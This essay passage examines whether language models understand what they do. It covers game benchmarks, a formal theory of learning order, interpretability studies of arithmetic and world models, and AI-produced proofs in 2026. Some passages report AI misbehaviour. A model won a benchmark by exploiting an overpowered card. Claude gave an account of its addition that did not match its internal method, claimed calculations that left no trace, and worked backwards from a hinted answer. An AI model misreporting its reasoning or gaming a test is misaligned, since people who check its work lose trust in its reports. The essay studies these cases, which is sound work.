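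That result was out of date within three months. Epoch AI began comparing models' scores after eight practice games with their scores after none. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, by October, practice added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setup and two or three to the scores of other leading models. Epoch also recruited 15 people, 13 of whom finished, and found that GPT-6 Astra's average score was above the median human's.

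Astra at first earned perfect scores on more than half its attempts by exploiting one card that Epoch AI calls overpowered. Epoch banned the card, even though Epoch's best human player had used it too. A teacher might also object to a pupil who found a shortcut through the exercises, but finding the shortcut is still a kind of learning.

It isn't clear whether models now learn the game as quickly as people do. People can't be made to forget their practice games, so Epoch compared their first two games with their last two, which may overstate how much they learned. An outside audit found that the models' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch says stronger models take better notes, so the improvement may have as much to do with deciding what to write down as with playing well.

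ARC-AGI-3 is another set of unfamiliar games, in which the player has to find out what to do. When it launched earlier in 2026, the leading models its makers tested all scored below 1 percent, according to R&D World. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in this setup the model used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public.

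Counting actions leaves out the reasoning between them, and Astra's run used a great deal of computing. Still, the result weakens any general claim that models need far more experience than people. Models need far more text for their initial training, but a trained model can sometimes learn a new game in fewer moves than a person. Keeping its earlier reasoning probably helps the model for the same reason that a student does better when they don't have to restart a problem after every step.

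### Arithmetic before algebra

Schools teach arithmetic before algebra because the algebra lesson makes no sense without it. Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, gives this idea an exact form. A mind, which could be a person or a neural network, has some concepts from the start and a set of rules for acquiring others. A rule (*S*, *c*) says that once the mind has every concept in the set *S*, it can acquire the concept *c*. If *K* is everything the mind has now, one round of applying the rules gives

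Φ(*K*) = *K* ∪ {*c* : there is a rule (*S*, *c*) with *S* ⊆ *K*}.

Applying Φ again and again to the starting concepts, until nothing new appears, gives the mind's understanding horizon, which is everything it could ever reach. Two minds can have the same horizon and get there in a different order, as in Taşkesen's example of two children who can already count:

| Learner | Learns next | Then | Finally |
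| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic | Addition | Arrays of objects in rows | Multiplication |
| Visual | Arrays of objects in rows | Addition | Multiplication |

Explaining arrays through repeated addition would help the algorithmic learner but mean nothing to the visual learner, who hasn't learned addition yet. Both need at least three steps to reach multiplication, so if each lesson teaches one concept, two lessons are not enough, however good they are.

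Both children can get to multiplication only through a rule that requires addition and arrays. A teacher who sees either of them multiply with understanding can therefore infer that the child can add. But if a third learner also had a rule leading straight from counting to multiplication, it could multiply without being able to add, and the teacher's inference would fail. Examiners rely on this inference whenever they set a hard question and skip the easy ones.

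Language models may well be minds of the third kind. Developers usually train a network on arithmetic, algebra and calculus mixed together rather than in sequence, and it can get better at predicting an algebra textbook before it can add reliably. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT did better at programming than at arithmetic in Kortemeyer's physics course. Models are now much better at arithmetic, especially when they can run code, but strong models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

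How hard a task is for people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for other trained networks. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from rows, and a short calculation gives the best move in every position. Queen Mary University of London reports that game-playing programs could learn small versions of the game. On larger versions, they missed the best moves even after heavy training, and their predictions were close to random. These programs weren't language models, so this doesn't tell us which simple tasks a chatbot will get wrong.

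Taşkesen's theory offers a way to state the problem, but it isn't evidence about any particular model, since nobody has listed a language model's rules. It also leaves out forgetting and treats a concept as something a mind either has or lacks. Nor does it require concepts to be true, so Benny's mistaken rule for decimals would count as a concept, as would anything he built on it. People's abilities are uneven too, and a professor of algebra may be slow at mental arithmetic. But the professor can normally add when it matters, while someone has to check whether a model can.

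### Whether the route matters

A model could understand chemistry even if it learned the subject from more text than anyone could read, in no sensible order. Taşkesen's comparison of two children suggests this. Both end up with the same four concepts, and no teacher would say that the visual learner fails to understand multiplication because that child learned arrays before addition.

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment takes this further. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy has learned nothing, yet it could explain and use whatever Davidson could, so it would pass every test for Hills's six abilities. Many people conclude that it would understand philosophy. Davidson himself thought that it couldn't mean anything by its words, because it had never used them in contact with the world. His view has something in common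 with the octopus argument. Someone who agrees with him can still deny that a model understands chemistry, but not on the grounds that it will get chemistry questions wrong.

Student-like understanding includes having learned the subject as people do, so how a model learned bears directly on whether it has that understanding. Training on trillions of tokens in no particular order is clear evidence against such understanding, whatever the model can now do.

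For someone who wants to rely on a model, how it was trained matters mainly for judging abilities they haven't tested. A student who can do algebra has almost certainly spent years on arithmetic, so an employer needn't ask about it. A model's training gives less assurance, so the employer should test its arithmetic separately. Once the model has correctly done enough sums of the kind the job requires, when or how it learned to add hardly matters.

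Even then, the employer has to know whether the knowledge is in the model itself or only in its context. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 34 at translating into Kalamang with the grammar book in its context, but in a new conversation without the book, it would score 11 again.

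## Evidence from inside the network

Teachers have to infer what a student knows from what the student says and does. With a language model, researchers can also record the numbers inside the network while it answers a question, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, is the most direct way to find out whether a model calculated an answer or had stored it. So far it has worked best on small networks and short questions.

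### Features and circuits

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers. Just as two numbers specify a point on graph paper, this list specifies a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for something, such as a particular bridge or the state of Texas. The farther the point lies in that direction, the more active the feature is.

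Many researchers think that a network represents more features than it has numbers by using directions that overlap slightly, so that one number contributes to many features. Beckmann and Queloz caution that this theory may prove wrong. To separate the features, researchers train a second network to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features chosen from millions. They work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

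A circuit is a set of connections through which features activate or suppress one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one test, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate step and did not rely only on a memorised answer, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

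### A network that learned to add on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account of a circuit, in a much smaller network. The researchers trained a one-layer network on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 − 113 = 13. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and was never given a rule.

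The trained network converted each number into a rotation. One step on a 113-step circle is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13.

The network stores a turn as its cosine and sine, and it combines two turns, *A* and *B*, using these identities from school trigonometry:

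cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 55 and 71, this gives

cos(*A* + *B*) = (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750

sin(*A* + *B*) = (0.083)(−0.692) + (−0.997)(−0.722) = 0.662

These are the cosine and sine of 41.4 degrees. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leaves the cosine and sine unchanged.

It then scores every possible answer by cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *C* is the turn for that answer. The right answer scores 1, but on this circle the next number, 14, would score 0.998, which is too close. The network avoids near-ties by using five circles at once, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five count equally, the scores for three possible answers to 55 + 71 are:

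| Answer | ×14 | ×35 | ×41 | ×42 | ×52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 21 scores almost as high as 13 on two of the five circles, but its scores on the other three are low enough to rule it out. Only the correct answer, 13, gets the maximum score on all five.

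### How the researchers detected the change

Early in training, the network got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs, like a pupil who has memorised part of a multiplication table. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. They removed the five circles' contribution from the network's output and measured its error on the training pairs. Removing them should badly damage a network that calculates the answers but hardly affect one that has memorised them. They also tested the network with only the five circles kept.

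| Passes through the data | Error without the five circles | Error with only the five circles | Answers to unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Become nearly all right |

The general method was therefore forming for about 8,000 passes while the network was still failing on new sums. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers. Training included a penalty for large weights, which favoured the compact method over a long list of stored sums. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never made the jump.

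In the finished network, removing any one of the five circles greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 percent. This is excellent evidence that the network calculates its answers. But the network was tiny and did nothing else, and Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also learned to add using repeating waves and trigonometric identities. Networks don't always learn this method, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a common pattern, but also reviews work in which different training settings produced networks that added in different ways.

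*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the network turns multiplication on a clock into addition. A clock with seven positions shows how this can work. The powers of 3 on that clock are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 and looks up the fifth power, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5.

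Researchers had missed this because they looked for the circles that suit addition and found what seemed to be a jumble of every frequency. They took it as a sign that networks multiply in a way that is harder to understand. Researchers may fail to find a tidy method inside a network because they used the wrong tool.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A commercial language model adds in a less tidy way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude worked out 36 + 59 without writing any steps. It ran several computations side by side, rather than simply recalling a stored answer or following the method taught in schools. One computation estimated the size of the answer, at about 92 according to Beckmann and Queloz. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a third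 computation, which gave the last two digits as 95.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them "in its head".

People have limited insight into their own arithmetic too. Most adults know at once that 6 + 9 is 15 and couldn't say how the answer came to mind, but they can usually report the larger steps. Someone who added 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 and taking away 1 would normally say so rather than claim to have carried the 1. Anthropic remarks only that people don't know all the details of how their brains work, so we can't tell from this whether people misreport their methods as often as Claude does.

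The gap matters to anyone who wants to learn about a model by questioning it. The rules Benny described matched his written answers, including the wrong ones. Claude correctly explained a way to add 36 and 59, which is some evidence that it understands carrying. But its explanation wouldn't help a teacher predict which sums it would get wrong, because Claude wasn't using that method.

A model that writes out its steps before answering may depend on them, but it doesn't always. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, producing steps that led to the hinted answer.

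### Orbits without Newton's law

Accurate predictions don't require knowledge of the principle behind them. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity behind them.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. The predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems that weren't in the training data.

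Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the true force and had it predict the force in other cases. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the predictions.

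They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave the true masses, distances and velocities to a simple program that predicts each force from the most similar known cases, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

That comparison favours the simple program, because the network had to work from positions alone. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit. Because the masses don't change during an orbit, the network only had to account for distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a wrong formula. Missing information about mass is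 therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The study tested what the network did on a new task after more training but didn't trace its internal computations, so the network may contain something related to force that the task failed to reveal. Even so, a student who could predict every orbit but gave a different law of gravity for each set of solar systems would not understand gravity.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the language models o3 (from OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied, much like a model that defines a rhyme scheme and then breaks it.

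### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz cite different evidence from inside networks for each of their three levels, or tiers, of understanding.

**Conceptual understanding** means connecting the many ways something can appear. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The feature was active when the model read about the bridge in different languages, read a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", or received a picture of it. Its strongest activations were all for that bridge. The feature also affected what the model wrote. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features for smallness and oppositeness when asked for the opposite of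 "small" in English, French or Chinese.

**State-of-the-world understanding** means connecting concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and tracking those facts as they change. The best evidence for this tracking comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. A single move can flip many discs to the other colour, so the list doesn't directly show which player owns which square.

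Researchers trained simple detectors, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers. Simple probes failed when trained to classify discs as "black" or "white", but succeeded when trained to classify them as "mine" or "yours". When researchers altered a disc in this internal board, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that such a board may be incomplete. They trained several networks on Othello and then trained them further to reproduce the board. The reproduced boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real boards, as if the networks kept only the information needed to choose a legal move. But learning the game also helped with other questions about the board. One network trained on games later identified which colour had more discs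 with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the same kind of network without that training.

**Principled understanding** means grasping a rule that unifies many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Nanda and colleagues' network, which replaced thousands of stored sums with one method. This is the clearest case of a principle inside a network, but that network never learned a language. Beckmann and Queloz also cite studies which found that language models use repeating waves for ordinary addition too, alongside rougher estimates like the one Claude made for 36 + 59.

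They add that a circuit normally stays fixed after training, so finding one doesn't show that a model can discover a new principle while solving a problem. At the time, language models' difficulty with puzzles that require such discovery supported this point. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 has since weakened it, although the score doesn't show which internal methods the model used.

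### General methods among shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz think language models differ from people mainly in using a "motley mix" of methods for the same task. Some of these methods are general and some are crude, and they run in parallel with little coordination. People also use shortcuts, but they can notice when one is failing and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. Beckmann and Queloz see little sign that language models do this.

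In an example from logic, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the form of an argument, but other circuits, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can override it. A model is therefore more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being fruits than an equally valid one about apples being institutions. Psychologists have found the same bias in people, so models differ from people here in degree.

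Othello-GPT may also choose legal moves in two different ways within the same game. It seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are left.

Researchers can partly separate stored answers from general methods. In one experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. A similar technique might one day show how much of a good exam result came from recall.

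A model may solve one problem by a sound method and the next by a shortcut, which also makes it hard to generalise from one success.

### Whether a model uses what researchers find

A probe may extract information that the model never uses. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the example of a climate model. An expert could identify jet streams in its output even if nothing in the program stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the program understands jet streams. Vafa and colleagues add that a probe may find several different descriptions of the board in the same network, without showing which of them the network relies on.

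Changing the representation is a better test, as when the researchers replaced Texas with California. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test with a medical question about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the question never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A medical student would connect symptoms to a diagnosis and then to another symptom in much the same way.

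Another case was less clear. The patient was a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain. The question was sensible because the answer could help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the trace whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or reached the question some other way.

Even a successful intervention gives only a partial explanation. In some of their other tests, Lindsey and colleagues had to change features far beyond their normal strength to affect the answer, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also traced a substitute for the model, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, rather than the model itself. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, explains the method. The substitute only approximates the original, so they checked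 their main findings on Claude itself. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Anthropic says that a person needed several hours to interpret a trace of even a few dozen words.

Before accepting that such work has found human-like abilities inside models, Freiesleben would want researchers to reliably connect internal structures with something as broad as reasoning, not just with a landmark or a sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the 2026 studies of clock arithmetic used networks built for that one task. Results from these systems cannot show how the leading models of late 2026 add two numbers, let alone how they find a proof.

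## Research problems that no student has been set

Nobody seems to have traced how a leading model finds a proof, but people can check whether the proof is right. Models produced a great many proofs during 2026. They solved problems whose answers mathematicians had kept private, and then problems that nobody had been able to answer.

Solving either kind of problem is stronger evidence of understanding than passing an exam, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has published or that nobody knows. It may well have memorised useful methods, as any professor has. Someone who picks the right method for a new problem and makes it work has shown transfer, the sign of understanding that teachers rely on most.

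### First Proof

First Proof is a non-profit project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the project began with ten statements that had come up in the organisers' work and whose proofs weren't on the internet.

For First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians sent in problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most 12 pages, and the organisers chose ten. Between 2 and 5 October, five AI systems had 24 hours each, with one attempt per problem and no human help. Thirty experts then met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to mark the answers without knowing which system had written them (First Proof, 2026).

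The referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting the earlier work a proof relies on). According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), two or three referees marked each answer on a scale from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its correctness marks averaged at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that a wrong answer could score less than a blank one, which scored zero.

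| System | Models it used | Correct answers out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra worked alone. The others used a harness, which is software that calls a model many times, breaks up the problem and checks the work. Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. MerLean used Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so the scores reflect whole systems and not just the models in them. With only ten problems, the gap between 9 and 7 may be luck.

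Astra's ten answers cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. In the second batch, in June, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two fewer problems, at a cost of $3,200 and $117 respectively. The problems and the marking were different, so the comparison doesn't measure the rate of progress. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that one system in June had used a method that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Some of the success therefore comes from carrying out tedious work, although the method still has to suit the problem.

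Marks for writing and citation were much lower. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil got full marks for exposition on four answers, but about a third of its answers averaged below zero. Nine of its ten answers were correct, so at least two of the badly written ones must have been correct.

First Proof doesn't show how the systems compare with mathematicians. Nobody gave one mathematician the whole set. The contributors had solved all ten problems between them, but each had worked on a problem in their own field, without a 24-hour limit.

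### Fifty problems in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts across theoretical physics. They estimate that a typical one would take a world expert in the right speciality about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a problem from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. These adapted problems are much like word problems with new numbers, but at research level.

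One problem is to find the Page time of a certain black hole, roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops rising. A published paper works out a similar case in five-dimensional spacetime, but this problem is set in four. A solver has to recognise the relevant theory, adapt the equations and solve them by computer, taking care at the end points, where the equations are hard to handle. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve it. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as Benny applied his rule for multiplying decimals to addition.

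Each model ran once with web search and once without. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 50:

| Model | With web search | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of them wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. The one problem that Astra failed, which every other model also failed, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and it was worded somewhat like a trick question.

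Removing web search made little difference to the models' results, although many problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. GPT-4 had the same "open-book" advantage on the bar exam, but here the literature didn't contain the answers. There may have been some leakage, because a few contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The test also checked only final answers, so a faulty argument that led to the right answer would have passed.

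Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which the solver uses known techniques to extend a known result. Supervisors often give such problems to new graduate students to introduce them to the field. Astra's score is therefore good evidence that it could do a research apprentice's calculations in far more areas than any one person could, but no evidence that it could come up with a theory.

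### Problems that nobody had solved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Forty-two percent came with a complete formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

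OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It fully solved about 234 of them (63 percent of 372), or roughly 6 percent. Specialists had failed to solve these problems, sometimes for decades, so 6 percent is a better result here than it would be in an exam. The release is weaker than First Proof in another way, because OpenAI chose the problems and published the successes, whereas First Proof fixed its ten problems in advance and published every answer.

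One of the October results concerns the zeta function, a formula that mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The inputs at which it equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced, and the ones that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always ½. OpenAI's model proved that it is never more than ⅞ and, by symmetry, never less than ⅛.

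The result limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the standard estimate. If no zero has a real part above ⅞, the error is at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^80 that is about 10^70, whereas it would be about 10^40 if Riemann's conjecture is true.

The full conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, fell six weeks later. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

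1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several that other people had written.

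In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they rely on no extra assumptions.

The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that contrasts OpenAI's single prompts with the months Alpöge spent working with Claude. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge began with an easier case and steered the work towards one that seemed to suit a combination of two ideas. He says a decisive idea near the end came from Claude. It is hard to say how much of the understanding behind the proof was Alpöge's and how much was Claude's.

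Models have also found mistakes in human proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which another author had written without AI. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used different AI models to find problems in it. Following someone else's explanation is one of Hills's six abilities, and finding an error in an explanation is good evidence of having followed it. These models seem to have done far better than those in the potemkin tests, which often misjudged their own answers, but nobody has reported how many false alarms they raised.

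### Choosing what to work on

In all these cases, a person had chosen the problem. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents to suggest new physics problems, the agents focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. They were also bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original was too hard. Chandra and colleagues say this is only their impression, which they can't quantify.

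Others have tried to measure research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *rTaste* (2026) cites several such efforts. One is *TASTE* (August 2026), by Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton, which studies whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested six models on producing research ideas. The models read literature that stopped in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and general methods as people did, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them gave their lowest ratings to the approaches that no human had tried, which suggests that these were not missed opportunities.

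The experts thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in their chances of success. Published papers have an advantage here because failed ideas are seldom published. Even so, models seem much worse at planning promising research than at solving the problems they are given. This gap is unusual in a person, but not unheard of. New doctoral students often work on a problem their supervisor chose, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the subject. But we would worry about a professor who could solve almost any problem in the field and yet rarely had a promising idea.

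### Proofs that nobody has digested

In the past, mathematicians could usually assume that whoever proved a theorem understood it and could help others to understand it too. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that these things are now coming apart. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, divides the work on a problem into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
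2. Someone verifies that it is correct.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. It enters the textbooks, usually in a more general form and with a better proof than the first one.

Progress at one stage used to bring progress at the others, so counting solved problems was a reasonable measure of how mathematics was progressing. AI has made the first two stages much faster, but not the rest. Tao expects a backlog at every later stage, which he calls "proof indigestion".

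The Riemann proof has passed only the first two. On the day of the announcement, Tao's (2026) blog post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, with a human-readable proof about the flow of fluids first and the Riemann proof last. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) cites Alpöge's estimate that a written version of the Riemann proof would run past 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

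People have had to work hard to make AI proofs readable. In September, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking the AI's contribution to another proof about fluids until it was in an acceptable form. Buckmaster then explained the main ideas to Tao over the phone.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Tao. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people. Their reasoning is roughly this:

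1. A proof is special because it lets mathematicians see for themselves that a theorem is true, without taking anyone's word for it.
2. They can do this only if they can grasp the proof and share its ideas with one another.
3. Nobody can grasp 17 million lines of Lean.
4. So those lines don't do for mathematicians what a proof is supposed to do.

The first premise describes an ideal. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often have to trust colleagues in other fields. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can recheck the Lean proof, whereas most readers can't check a specialist's paper. The conclusion also depends on what "proof" means. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, under which a proof is a sequence of statements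 that each follow from axioms or earlier statements by fixed rules. Alpöge's is a proof in that sense, but Nesterov points out that mathematicians don't submit papers that strictly follow Hilbert's system.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than the truth of the theorem, and that they don't have it yet. For the same reason, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations". Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, fairly replies that knowing a statement to be true can be enormously valuable whether or not the proof is illuminating, but would still regard the work as unfinished.

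All of this is about what human readers understand, so it doesn't tell us whether Claude understood the proof. An author can understand a paper that nobody else has read, and a system could conceivably produce a correct proof without understanding it. Tao's rule has the same limit because it is about human authors. He says that a result shouldn't be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that otherwise the proof is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

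### Creativity in the solutions

Some mathematicians saw more than calculation in the October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. One of his own is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat up close, with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found this trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

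The trick wasn't new, but the model applied it successfully to two problems that Sauer hadn't connected with it. He is well placed to judge this because he knows how widely the trick had been used before. If a doctoral student had done the same, a supervisor would call it excellent evidence of transfer.

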